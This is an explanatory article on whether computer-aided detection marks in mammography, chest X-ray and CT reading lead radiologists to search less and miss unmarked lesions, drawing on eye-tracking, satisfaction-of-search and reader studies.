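# Reduced visual search when detection AI leaves a lesion unmarked

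## How readers search an image, with and without AI marks

Detection AI is software that marks places in a medical image where there may be a lesion, such as a tumour or a polyp. It is usually abbreviated CADe, for computer-aided detection, or CAD in older papers. Radiologists use it on mammograms, chest X-rays and CT scans, and endoscopists use it on live colonoscopy video. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance to manufacturers, defines such a device as one that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality. The clinician decides what to report and still has to search the unmarked parts. Since the late 1990s, researchers have asked whether people who see these marks search the rest of the image less, and whether they then miss lesions that the software failed to mark.

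Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, recorded the eye movements of 17 readers (the people who interpret the images), most of them radiologists or radiologists in training, as they searched 80 mammograms for cancerous masses. On one image, a reader looked around the breast and clicked on a harmless patch of tissue as the cancer, but never looked near the real cancer. The experiment did not use AI. If detection AI had already circled the harmless patch but not the cancer, the circle would be a mark (also called a prompt or cue), in this case a false one, and the cancer would be an unmarked lesion. Reading the same image without any AI output is called unaided reading. The question is whether this reader would be less likely to find the cancer with the circle on the screen than without it.

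Radiologists often miss cancers even without AI affecting their search. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 review, cites an estimate that radiologists misdiagnose 10 to 30 percent of breast cancers on screening mammograms. It also reports that nearly half of missed cancers are visible in retrospect.

### Marks, absent marks and the reader's response

A lesion is either present or absent at a given spot, and so is a mark, which gives four combinations.

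| | Mark | No mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Lesion** | Correct mark | Unmarked lesion |
| **No lesion** | False mark | Correctly left clear |

Sensitivity is the share of real lesions, or of diseased cases, that a reader or program finds. Specificity is the share of normal cases it correctly calls normal. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used these combinations in a set of chest X-rays. Of 120 X-rays with a single nodule or mass, 96 had a correct mark, 12 had no mark, and 12 had an unmarked lesion and a false mark elsewhere, like the mammogram above. Of 60 X-rays without a lesion, 48 had no mark and 12 had a false mark. The simulated AI therefore had a sensitivity of 96/120 and a specificity of 48/60, both 80 percent.

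People can respond to such software with compliance or reliance. Compliance means acting on a mark. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as accepting the lack of an alert as a true reflection of the world. Both terms describe behaviour, whether or not the person trusts the software. A reader complies with a false mark by reporting the harmless patch the software circled, and relies on the absence of a mark by skimming the rest of the breast because it has no circle. Either response could lead the reader to miss the cancer. An X-ray with a lesion but no marks isolates reliance, because there is no mark to comply with.

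Readers can easily come to rely on AI marks in screening because an image the software leaves unmarked is nearly always normal. Among 1,000 women screened, 5 might have breast cancer, the upper end of the range that Wolfe and colleagues give. Software with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity would mark four of the cancers and leave the fifth unmarked, along with 796 of the 995 images from healthy women. A reader who assumed every unmarked image was normal would be right 796 times in 797. The one error would be a missed cancer, which the software would display no differently from the unmarked normal images.

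The timing of AI marks affects how much a reader can rely on them. In second-reader use, the radiologist reads the whole image unaided, then turns the marks on and looks again. In concurrent reading, the marks are visible from the start. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, a 2017 paper from the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial, suggests that having to read every scan twice may have put radiologists off second-reader software and led to the interest in concurrent use. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, several studies found concurrent reading faster, with minimally poorer performance. Both arrangements remain current, and *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis from October 2026, lists a lung-nodule program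 that works either way. According to the FDA, clinical performance may depend on factors that include the timing, number, size and shape of the marks. Second-reader use protects the unaided search only if the reader completes it, and a reader who knows that marks are coming may cut it short.

### What eye-tracking measures

An eye tracker lights the eye with infrared and films it. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) explain in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* that the system works out where on the screen the person is looking by comparing the reflection from the cornea with the centre of the pupil. The eyes move over an image in jumps, called saccades, and pause between them. A pause counts as a fixation if it lasts for a minimum time set in the software. Wolfe and colleagues used 50 milliseconds, while Brunyé and colleagues give 99 as an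 example. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* that changing such settings can alter the number and length of fixations, so counts from two laboratories may not be comparable.

Most of the evidence rests on measures derived from fixations. Dwell time is the total time the eyes spend on a region. Matsumoto and colleagues counted all gaze within a box around the lesion plus a margin of 50 pixels, which is about 1.1 degrees of visual angle, or just over a centimetre on the screen at their viewing distance of 60 centimetres. Time to first fixation is the time from the appearance of the image until the gaze first enters the region. Coverage is the share of the image that falls within a set distance of at least one fixation. Matsumoto and colleagues measured it as the share of small squares in the lung fields that the gaze path crossed, with the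 same 50-pixel margin.

The set distance represents the useful field of view, the area around a fixation within which the reader can notice a target. Its size depends on the task. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe two attempts to measure it for nodules on chest X-rays. One found that a radius of 3.5 degrees was most effective. In the other, which showed each film for 300 milliseconds, detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from fixation. Many studies of flat images have assumed a circle 5 degrees across. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, an experiment on CT scans, used a circle 2.5 degrees across because the useful field shrinks as images grow more complex. Halving the width cuts the circle's area to a quarter, so the same eye movements can give very different coverage figures.

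For this reason, Wu and Wolfe advise caution about any claim that a reader examined a given percentage of an image. They have more trust in relative claims, such as that readers looked at more of the image under one condition than another, unless the useful field changed between conditions. AI marks could conceivably cause such a change. If readers took in less around each fixation when marks were on the screen, a measure that draws the same fixed circle around every fixation would not show it.

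A reader can fixate close to a lesion without noticing it. When the mammogram readers were looking about 2 degrees from the cancer, their next saccade went to it only about 30 percent of the time. Wolfe and colleagues therefore also computed coverage as a probability. Each fixation gives every nearby point some chance of registering with the reader, and the chances accumulate. If one fixation gives a point a chance of 0.3 and another gives it 0.2, the combined chance is 1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.2) = 0.44. The formula assumes that what a reader attends to at one fixation is independent of the last, an assumption the researchers call a probable over-simplification.

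### Three kinds of miss

In the 1970s Harold Kundel and colleagues began to classify missed lesions by where the reader had looked and for how long. In a search error, the reader never looked at or near the lesion. In a recognition error, the reader looked at it only briefly. In a decision error, the reader looked at it long enough to suggest that something there had caught their interest, but did not report it. In Kundel's work on lung nodules, about 30 percent of misses were search errors, 25 percent recognition errors and 45 percent decision errors.

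The dwell time used to separate recognition errors from decision errors is a convention. Wolfe and colleagues, following Kundel, set it at a total of 480 milliseconds, while Brunyé and colleagues report studies that used 600 and 1,000. They also point out that a long look can mean the reader is struggling to make sense of a spot, so it does not prove that the reader recognised a possible lesion. Readers can also look briefly at something conspicuous without noticing it. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, 20 of 24 radiologists searching CT scans for lung nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla inserted in the last scan, although their eyes rested on it for a third of a second on average.

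The mammogram experiment gives separate figures for misses like the one in the opening case. Search errors accounted for 25 percent of misses when readers reported nothing, and 40 percent when they clicked on a harmless spot instead of the cancer. The higher figure looks like satisfaction of search, in which a reader finds one abnormality and then misses another. But the experiment cannot show this, because each trial ended with the click and readers who chose the wrong spot had no chance to keep looking.

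An absent mark could lead a reader to miss a lesion at any of these stages. The reader may never look at the unmarked region, may pass over it too quickly, or may study the lesion, hesitate, and dismiss it because it is unmarked. Eye-tracking would show less search only in the first two cases. If detection fell with no change in gaze, that would suggest the problem lies in readers' decisions, and getting them to look at more of the image would then help little.

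### Unaided search is already incomplete

Unaided readers examine only part of an image. Rubin, Roos and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, tracked the gaze of 13 radiologists reading 40 CT scans of the lungs. The researchers had embedded 157 artificial nodules, each 5 millimetres across, at random places in the lung tissue. They counted tissue as searched if it lay within 50 pixels, about 3 centimetres, of any point of gaze. On average, the radiologists spent 3 minutes and 16 seconds on a scan and searched 26.7 percent of the lung.

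Of 992 correct detections, 990 were of nodules inside the zone the radiologist had searched. That zone included between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules, depending on the radiologist. In a review published the same year, *Lung Nodule and Cancer Detection in CT Screening*, Rubin (2015) calculated that readers missed between 9 and 45 percent of the nodules, 25 percent on average, because their gaze never came within range of them. The radiologists found 49 percent of all nodules on average, so roughly half of their misses were search errors. Individual sensitivity ranged from 30 to 73 percent, and readers who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules (correlation 0.62).

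The searched zone held 27 percent of the lung tissue but about three quarters of the nodules. If gaze had been unrelated to where the nodules were, the zone would have held only about 27 percent of them. Readers probably noticed many nodules from farther off and then looked at them, which put those nodules inside the zone. The near-perfect match between searching and finding is therefore partly a result of readers looking at what they had already found, and a reader who deliberately searched the remaining 73 percent would not necessarily detect every nodule there.

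On single mammograms, by contrast, Wolfe and colleagues found that readers who missed a cancer without clicking elsewhere had covered as much of the image as readers who correctly called a normal breast normal. Their test set was unusual in that three quarters of the images contained a cancer. They note that the result might change when cancers are rare, because people miss a larger share of rare targets (the prevalence effect). A CT scan also has hundreds of slices, so readers can leave far more of it unexamined. Experts look at less of an image than novices do because they have learned which parts seldom matter, so low coverage is not a fault in itself. A fall in coverage when AI marks are on could in principle be similarly efficient, and it is evidence of harm only if detection also falls.

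Readers' own reports are not enough to determine whether they searched less. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then pointed to where they thought they had looked. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where someone else might have looked.

### Defining the effect of a missing mark

The effect at issue is a difference between two detection rates for the same lesions:

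**effect = (share of unmarked lesions found with the AI on) − (share of the same lesions found unaided)**

A negative value means that the AI made readers miss lesions they would otherwise have found. To see why each part of the definition is needed, suppose 100 images each contain one lesion and the software marks 80 of them.

| Lesions found | 80 that the AI marks | 20 that the AI leaves unmarked | All 100 |
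|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60 (75%) | 8 (40%) | 68 |
| AI on | 76 (95%) | 6 (30%) | 82 |

With the AI on, detection of unmarked lesions falls by 10 percentage points, from 40% to 30%. Overall sensitivity still rises from 68% to 82%, so a trial that reports only total sensitivity cannot rule out this drop. Comparing marked with unmarked lesions while the AI is on overstates the harm. That gap is 65 points, and it would still be 55 points if the AI had done no harm and readers had found the same 8 unmarked lesions as before.

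Most of that gap comes from the lesions themselves. Software tends to miss lesions that are small, faint or hidden in dense tissue, and people often miss those too. Wolfe and colleagues found that images that took readers longer were also the ones they more often got wrong (a correlation of −0.82 across images). Across readers, speed and accuracy were barely correlated (0.08). They also cite an experiment in which experienced readers were slower to attend to cancers that had been missed in the clinic than to cancers that had been detected there. This shared difficulty also limits how much a reader and software can find together.

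Researchers can remove the confound by having people read the same lesions with and without the AI, or by randomly choosing which lesions get a mark. Matsumoto and colleagues did both, with at least two weeks between the two readings. But all three of their radiologists read with the marks first, so any effect of practice or fatigue can't be separated from the effect of the marks. Having half the readers start without the AI would have balanced this out. The sample was also small. Only 24 of the 180 X-rays had an unmarked lesion, so a single lesion changes one reader's detection rate in that group by about 4 percentage points.

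Two details of scoring can also distort the result. If researchers ask only whether the reader called the patient back, a reader who reported the circled harmless patch in the opening case gets credit for a cancer they never saw. Requiring readers to point to the lesion prevents this. A lower detection rate may also reflect greater reluctance to report anything. Researchers separate this reluctance from ability with d-prime, which measures how well an observer tells targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily they say yes. It is the z-score of the detection rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate, where a z-score converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If detection of unmarked lesions falls from 40 to 30 percent while false alarms fall from 10 to 6 percent, d-prime stays at about 1.03. The readers have become more cautious but no worse at telling lesions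 from normal tissue, although they still miss more lesions.

An experiment that removes AI marks at random may report a larger loss in detection than the same readers would have in the clinic. Random removal leaves some conspicuous lesions unmarked that a good commercial program would have caught, and unaided readers would most often have found these. The lesions that real software leaves unmarked are mostly harder to see. If unaided readers find only 2 of 20 such lesions, using the AI can make them miss at most those 2.

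## Missing a second abnormality after finding the first

Radiologists noticed decades before detection AI that a reader who finds one abnormality may miss a second. This is called satisfaction of search because Tuddenham in 1962 and Smith in 1967 suggested that a reader who has found something to explain the image feels satisfied and stops looking too soon. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), reports that about 30 years passed before anyone tested this explanation. If an AI mark affects a reader in the same way as a first finding, this older research should predict what happens to unmarked lesions.

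### The same lesion with and without a distractor

Counting missed second lesions isn't enough to show that finding the first one caused the misses. When Ashman and colleagues gave radiologists bone X-rays with several abnormalities, the radiologists detected about 78 percent of first findings and only about 40 percent of second and third ones. But readers tend to find the easiest abnormality first, so the later ones would be harder to find even if the first had no effect on the search.

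Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) removed this confound in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*. They took X-rays that contained real ("native") lesions and made a second version of each by adding a simulated nodule elsewhere. Readers judged both versions, and the researchers analysed only the responses about the native lesion. Because that lesion was identical in both versions, any change in how well readers detected it came from the nodule.

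The researchers measured accuracy with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the reader's threshold for reporting moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The average area across readers fell significantly when the nodule was present.

*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) later reanalysed this experiment together with one from 2000. If reports made with any degree of confidence count, readers detected 60 percent of the native lesions without the added nodule and 52 percent with it. This loss of about 8 percentage points is the same kind of difference as the effect of a missing AI mark, but the nodule caused it rather than the AI.

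### Why readers might miss the second lesion

Tuddenham and Smith proposed that readers miss the second abnormality because they stop searching early. If so, they should spend less time on an image once they have found something. The first finding may instead hold their attention, so that they look less at other regions even if their total viewing time stays the same.

Readers might also look at the second lesion for as long as usual but fail to recognise it. Adamo and colleagues describe two versions of this idea. In one, the first finding takes up working memory and attention that the reader needs to identify another. In the other, the first finding primes the reader to look for similar abnormalities, so a different kind goes unnoticed.

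Finally, readers might only become less willing to report a second lesion, which would leave d-prime unchanged.

### What reading times and gaze revealed

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten observers reading chest X-rays. In a typical reading of 46 seconds, the observers found the added nodule at 18 seconds and the native lesion at 25. They spent the same total time on images with one, two or no lesions, so finding a lesion did not simply end the search.

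Total time can hide reduced search, however, because it includes the time spent examining and reporting the nodule. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 chest CT experiment that avoided this problem by timing different slices of the scan separately. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest, while the total did not change significantly. Most of these readers were still in training.

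Eye-tracking on chest X-rays suggested that reduced search doesn't explain why radiologists miss a second abnormality. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998), 20 radiologists read ten X-rays, nine of them with a native lesion, with and without an added nodule. When they missed a native lesion, their gaze had rested on the area around it for 7.80 seconds if the nodule was present and 7.45 seconds if it was absent. Adding the nodule made them miss more lesions, but they didn't spend less time looking at the ones they missed. Nine lesions are too few to show that this holds for chest abnormalities in general.

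Under Kundel's dwell-time convention, misses after looks this long would count as decision errors. *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000) tested this by asking 20 observers to describe aloud what they were considering as they read. The transcripts suggested that most errors were failures to recognize the lesion, and that readers had seldom considered it and dismissed it. But talking aloud shrank the satisfaction of search effect, perhaps because it made people search more systematically, so the transcripts are evidence only about the errors that remained.

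How conspicuous each lesion is also matters. Samuel and colleagues (1995), in *Mechanism of satisfaction of search*, tracked the gaze of eight radiologists and found that obvious native abnormalities made subtle nodules harder to detect, but not the reverse. The radiologists had looked directly at most of the nodules they missed, but they looked for long only when the image had no native abnormality. Adamo and colleagues note that this experiment allowed at most 30 seconds per image and that readers ran out of time on more than 80 percent of trials. The time limit may have forced them to look only briefly.

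X-rays of the abdomen gave a different result. For some examinations, patients receive a contrast medium, which makes an organ such as the bowel stand out. Radiologists report fewer abnormalities outside the bowel on these images than on plain X-rays of the same patients. In *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1996), ten radiologists spent significantly less time looking at the regions without contrast than at the same regions on plain films. They missed abnormalities on the contrast images mostly because of faulty scanning, and on plain films mostly because of failures of recognition and decision. The researchers had picked the patients whose contrast images had produced the largest drops in an earlier experiment, so the result explains strong cases but gives little evidence of how common they are.

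The contrast medium is not an abnormality, and it affected the radiologists' search without their having to find anything first. It made one region conspicuous, and the examination was meant to assess that region. In both respects, it resembles an AI mark more closely than an added nodule does.

### Lost accuracy or a stricter threshold

The 2015 experiment repeated the original design with digital chest X-rays. Twenty radiologists read 64 images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the images already had another abnormality, such as an aneurysm, a rib fracture or a collapsed part of the lung. The nodule had no measurable effect on accuracy (P = 0.93) or on inspection time (P = 0.58), but it made readers more reluctant to report anything else (P < 0.001).

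| Reports at any confidence | Without nodule | With nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Native abnormalities detected | 46.7% | 39.5% |
| False alarms for other abnormalities | 17.4% | 11.6% |

These average rates give a d-prime of about 0.86 without the nodule and 0.93 with it. With the nodule present, the readers reported 7 percentage points fewer native abnormalities, but they did not search for less time or become worse at telling abnormal from normal.

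The earlier film experiments also showed a similar shift in threshold, which nobody recognised at the time, but they showed a real loss of accuracy as well. Among the reports that readers were most confident about, detection of native lesions fell from 44 to 39 percent with the nodule present and false alarms rose from 4 to 5 percent, whereas a stricter threshold would have reduced both.

Berbaum and colleagues could not explain why the effect had changed but suggested that radiologists' training and practice might be responsible. *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (2017) describes a follow-up in which 20 radiologists read 64 chest images at or near the end of a working day. Adamo and colleagues' review concludes that experiments with digital chest X-rays have mostly found the threshold shift, while older experiments with film mostly found a loss of detection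 with no drop in false alarms.

### The effect outside radiology

From about 2010, psychologists found similar errors in people with no medical training. Participants typically looked for T shapes among L shapes, with one T darker and easier to see than the other. Researchers in this field call the errors subsequent search misses, a name that does not assume the searcher was satisfied.

Adamo and colleagues review experiments that support several of the explanations. Cain, Adamo and Mitroff found that people never fixated on about half of the second targets they missed, a much larger share than in the chest studies. However, people rarely stopped searching immediately after finding the first target. Cain and Mitroff found that people missed fewer second targets if the first one disappeared once they had reported it, which suggests that keeping the first target in mind was using up working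 memory. In simulated baggage X-rays, Biggs and colleagues found fewer misses when the two targets were alike, and fewest when they were identical.

Some of these laboratory studies overstated the effect. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, criticised the practice of counting only trials in which people found the conspicuous target first. This discards trials in which the faint target was easy enough to find first, so the faint targets that remain are harder than average. They worked out the detection rate to expect if finding one target had no effect on the other:

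**expected rate = (p × q) / (p × q + 1 − p)**

Here p is the share of faint targets that people find. Among trials in which they find both targets, q is the share in which they find the conspicuous one first. The numerator covers trials in which people find the faint target second, and 1 − p covers trials in which they miss it.

Hollingworth and colleagues applied this correction in their 2026 experiment, in which 60 lay people searched for semi-transparent faces hidden in photographs of forests. Participants found 58.3 percent of the faint faces that appeared alone, but only 46.2 percent of the faint faces on trials in which they found an obvious face first. The formula gives an expected rate of 55.4 percent, so the way of counting accounts for about 3 of the 12 percentage points between the two rates.

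In the same experiment, participants did stop early. When they missed the only face in a scene, they searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up. When they found an obvious face but missed a faint one, they searched for 12.8 seconds, excluding the time spent reporting the obvious face. Those who quit sooner after finding a face tended to show a larger effect (correlation −0.32). In a smaller test with 18 radiologists, detection of faint faces fell from 68.5 to 50.0 percent, and the radiologists showed a similar tendency to stop early.

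Part of this early stopping may have been a sensible response to the odds. Each lay participant saw 36 scenes with an obvious face, 12 of which also had a faint one, and 24 scenes without an obvious face, 12 of which had a faint one. A faint face was therefore less likely to be present when there was an obvious face (one in three) than when there wasn't (one in two). The odds are very different in cancer screening, where a reader who has found nothing is usually looking at a normal image.

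### Whether an AI mark acts like a first finding

The analogy is strongest when the AI correctly marks one lesion and leaves another unmarked. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) gives a hypothetical example. An AI flags a suspicious mass in a woman's left breast, and the radiologist agrees, stops searching, and misses a small cluster of suspicious calcifications in the right breast. The radiologist might have made the same error after finding the mass unaided.

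Unlike an abnormality the reader has found, a mark comes from the software and may be false. The absence of a mark is also evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a faint spot has a 20 percent chance of being a lesion, and the software marks 80 percent of lesions and 5 percent of harmless spots like this one. If the software leaves the spot unmarked, the odds of a lesion fall from 1 to 4 (0.25) to 0.25 × 0.20/0.95 = 0.053, a probability of about 5 percent. The missing mark therefore gives the reader a reason to dismiss the spot, which finding a nodule elsewhere in the lung would not do. The calculation overstates this reason if the software tends to miss the same lesions that look faint to the reader.

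In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) added simulated AI marks to the original design. Sixteen observers read 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule, and the simulated AI marked every added nodule and nothing else. The ROC area for native abnormalities fell from 0.68 to 0.65 when the nodule and its mark were present. This loss did not differ significantly from the loss in earlier experiments without marks (P = 0.52), so the marks did not prevent satisfaction of search, and there was no clear sign that they made it worse.

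Readers' thresholds were somewhat stricter than in the earlier experiments (P = 0.052), which the researchers thought might indicate less visual search. But this was a comparison between separate experiments, and readers can adopt a stricter threshold without searching less, as the 2015 results showed. The design also could not test reliance on absent marks. The system marked only possible nodules, but the native abnormalities were of many kinds, so the absence of a mark on one of them gave the reader little information. The nodule and the mark always appeared together, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

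An older experiment did separate them. In *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993), four radiology residents saw chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes. Two short lines showed them beforehand where to look. On some trials, a circle 5 degrees across also surrounded that region on the X-ray. The residents had to say whether there was a tumour inside the region and whether there was one just outside it. They knew that tumours were equally likely in both places and that a tumour in one place did not predict a tumour in the other.

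| | No circle | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours detected inside | 59% | 81% |
| False alarms inside | 44% | 36% |
| Tumours detected outside | 35% | 18% |
| False alarms outside | 16% | 15% |

The circle halved detection of tumours just outside it. False alarms there hardly changed, so greater caution does not explain the loss. The rates correspond to a fall in d-prime from about 0.61 to 0.12. The ROC area also fell, from 0.62 to 0.56, but with four readers this drop was not statistically significant. Residents were equally likely to report a tumour outside the circle whether or not they had reported one inside, so the loss did not depend on a first finding.

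In a related experiment with ten other residents, Krupinski and colleagues replaced three quarters of the image outside the region with plain grey. This cut false alarms from 43 to 29 percent when the region was not circled, but brought no improvement when it was circled, where the rate was already 30 percent. The residents seem to have almost entirely ignored the surroundings of a circled region. However, the images were only flashed briefly, so the experiment measures attention near a mark and can't show how a radiologist would search a whole image with time to move their eyes.

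AI could therefore lead a reader to miss an unmarked lesion in three ways. The reader may treat an accepted mark as a first finding, a mark may draw attention whether or not the reader accepts it, or the reader may rely on the absence of marks elsewhere. The table shows when each would make readers miss more lesions than they would without AI.

| Image with an unmarked lesion | Accepted mark acts as a first finding | Mark draws attention | Reader relies on absent marks |
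|---|---|---|---|
| Another mark, which the reader accepts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another mark, which the reader rejects | No | Yes | Yes |
| No marks at all | No | No | Yes |
| Another accepted mark, but the lesion is of a kind the software does not look for | Yes | Yes | No |

All three predict a loss in the first row, so an experiment that uses only such images can't distinguish between the three. The last row describes the 2007 experiment and assumes that readers know what the software looks for.

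Images with no marks are the clearest test of whether readers are relying on the AI or showing satisfaction of search, since only reliance predicts a loss there. If readers find fewer lesions on these images than they do unaided, satisfaction of search can't be the reason unless they have found something else themselves. The loss could still come from less search or from a stricter threshold for reporting a lesion. If the loss appears only on images with marks, reliance is a poor explanation, and the contrast studies and the circle experiment are better evidence of the cause.

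## Mammography software and the first evidence on unmarked cancers, 1998 to 2015

Detection AI first became routine in mammography, which let researchers study real cancers that commercial software had left unmarked. The FDA approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker program on 26 June 1998. The agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes it as intended for second-reader use. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* cited studies in which it raised detection from about 80 to almost 88 of every 100 cancers.

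In 2001, US radiologists used such software on fewer than 5 percent of screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for the software in 2002. Within a few years radiologists were using it on almost three quarters of screening mammograms, as NEJM Clinician reported.

### How the early software worked

Second Look, which the FDA approved in January 2002, was typical of programs from the film era. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) explains that an operator loaded the developed films into a machine, which scanned them with a laser and analysed the digital copies. To find microcalcifications (tiny deposits of calcium), the program intensified small bright spots, compared them with the local background and analysed their shapes. It then grouped spots that lay within 3 millimetres of each other and kept groups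 of more than three. To find masses, it looked for bright, roughly round regions in a coarser copy of the image and compared their size and shape with reference values. Finally, it weighed all the detections from one woman's films together and kept those most likely to be cancer.

The machine printed its results on paper, with rectangles around possible calcifications and ellipses around possible masses. The radiologist was supposed to read the films as usual, decide whether the woman needed further tests, and only then look at the printout and recheck the marked places. The instructions did not require a second look if there were no marks.

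The FDA concluded that, used this way, the software did not increase the risk of missing a lesion. It inferred this from the instructions, not from a comparison of how well readers found unmarked cancers with and without the printout. In the main prospective study, ten radiologists read 3,946 mammograms and recommended further tests in 657 cases, then added 20 more after seeing the printouts. Because the study counted additions to a finished reading, it can't show whether the radiologists would have read differently if they hadn't expected a printout.

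Second Look marked 791 of 930 cancers that radiologists had detected at screening (85 percent), but only 63 percent of 177 cancers that they had overlooked on earlier mammograms. It also made many false marks, as did its competitors. *In CAD We Trust?* (Yeager, 2012) reports a calculation by the imaging researcher Robert Nishikawa. Among 1,000 women screened, about four have cancer, and a radiologist may miss one of the four cancers. With two false marks per woman on average, the radiologist must go through about 2,000 false marks to find the one correct mark that reveals the missed cancer. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists in one early study rejected 97.4 percent of marks.

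### Readers with the software and readers without it

Readers who dismissed most of the software's marks may still have trusted it when it marked nothing. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes signs of this in data from a British trial of ImageChecker. Fifty readers read 180 cases with and without the software, which did not significantly affect their sensitivity or specificity. But when readers were unsure about a normal case without the software, they tended to move towards the correct decision with it. The researchers suspected that readers found the absence of marks reassuring.

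This would have been reasonable. Each of the trial's three sets had 60 cases, on average 20 cancers and 40 normal cases. In each set, the software left 6 to 11 normal cases and only 1 or 2 cancers without any marks. At the midpoints of those ranges, having no marks cut the odds of cancer by more than half, whereas a mark somewhere on the films raised them by only about a sixth.

To study how readers responded to the software's misses, Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers. The software had correctly marked 10 of the cancers, marked only the wrong places on 11, and left 9 with no marks. Twenty readers from the trial (12 radiologists, seven radiographers trained to read mammograms, and one breast clinician) read the set once, with the software. The researchers did not tell them that the software would miss far more cancers than before.

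The readers recalled only 52 percent of the cancers, meaning they asked for those women to have further tests. The cancers might have been hard to see, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same 60 cases unaided. These readers recalled 68 percent of the cancers.

| Share of cases recalled | With software (20 readers) | Unaided (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
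| 11 cancers, marks only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases, false marks | 8% | 13% |
| 18 normal cases, no marks | 6% | 12% |

Because both groups read the same films, the difficulty of the unmarked cancers can't explain the 25-point difference between the groups (P < 0.001). Nor could accepting a mark have cut the search short on films that had no marks. The loss was smaller, at 13 points, when there were marks elsewhere. This pattern suggests that readers relied on the absence of marks, but the scoring may have contributed to it, because the researchers counted any recall of a woman with cancer as correct, even if a false mark had prompted it.

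Differences between the readers are harder to rule out. The researchers planned the unaided reading only after seeing the first results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with the software recalled fewer cases of every type, including correctly marked cancers. For those cancers, the difference was 9 points and not statistically significant. If it arose because this group was more reluctant to recall anyone, subtracting it leaves a loss of 16 points for cancers with no marks and 4 points for cancers with marks elsewhere.

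A stricter threshold for recall also accounts for some of the loss. On the cases with no marks, the average rates correspond to a d-prime of about 1.07 unaided and 0.75 with the software. The researchers then set aside six cancers as probably invisible on mammograms, four of them unmarked. For the remaining unmarked cancers, detection was 54 percent unaided and 33 percent with the software, and d-prime was about 1.28 and 1.12. Most of the 21-point loss on these cancers could therefore come from greater reluctance to recall, whether the software or the choice of readers caused that reluctance. But the six excluded cancers may not all have been invisible. Nobody using the software recalled two of them, but six of the 19 unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other.

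The set was also unusually misleading, because a third of the cases without marks were cancers and the readers had learned from the trial to expect far fewer. Only ten of the 20 readers answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. The results show what can happen when readers trust software that has become much worse without their knowing, and probably exaggerate the loss with software that performs as they expect.

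### The same radiologists with and without the software

Readers recall marked cases more often than unmarked ones. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found a strong association in 315 cancers and 861 normal cases. But software marks what looks suspicious, and readers would recall many of those cases even without a mark.

Stephen Taplin, Carolyn Rutter and Constance Lehman removed this confound in an experiment published in 2006. Nineteen radiologists read 341 screening mammograms twice, six months apart, once with the software and once without. The researchers had selected the cases from more than 56,000 mammograms taken between 1996 and 1998. Of the women, 114 developed breast cancer within a year, 113 developed it between 13 months and two years after the mammogram, and 114 remained free of cancer for two years. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's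 Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* gives the detection rates for cancers that appeared within a year:

| | Unaided | With software |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Marked by the software | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Not marked | 37.4% | 30.1% |

With the software, the radiologists detected 7.3 percentage points fewer of the unmarked cancers, a drop of about a fifth from their unaided rate. Detection of marked cancers rose by only 0.4 points, and overall detection hardly changed. The gap in detection between marked and unmarked cancers was 53 points with the software, but it was already 45 points in the unaided readings.

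The difference between the software's effect on marked and unmarked lesions was statistically significant, and cancers that appeared in the second year showed a similar pattern. Taplin thought the radiologists may have deferred to the software over their own interpretation. The software also made them slightly better at clearing women without cancer, so here too they may have become more reluctant to recall.

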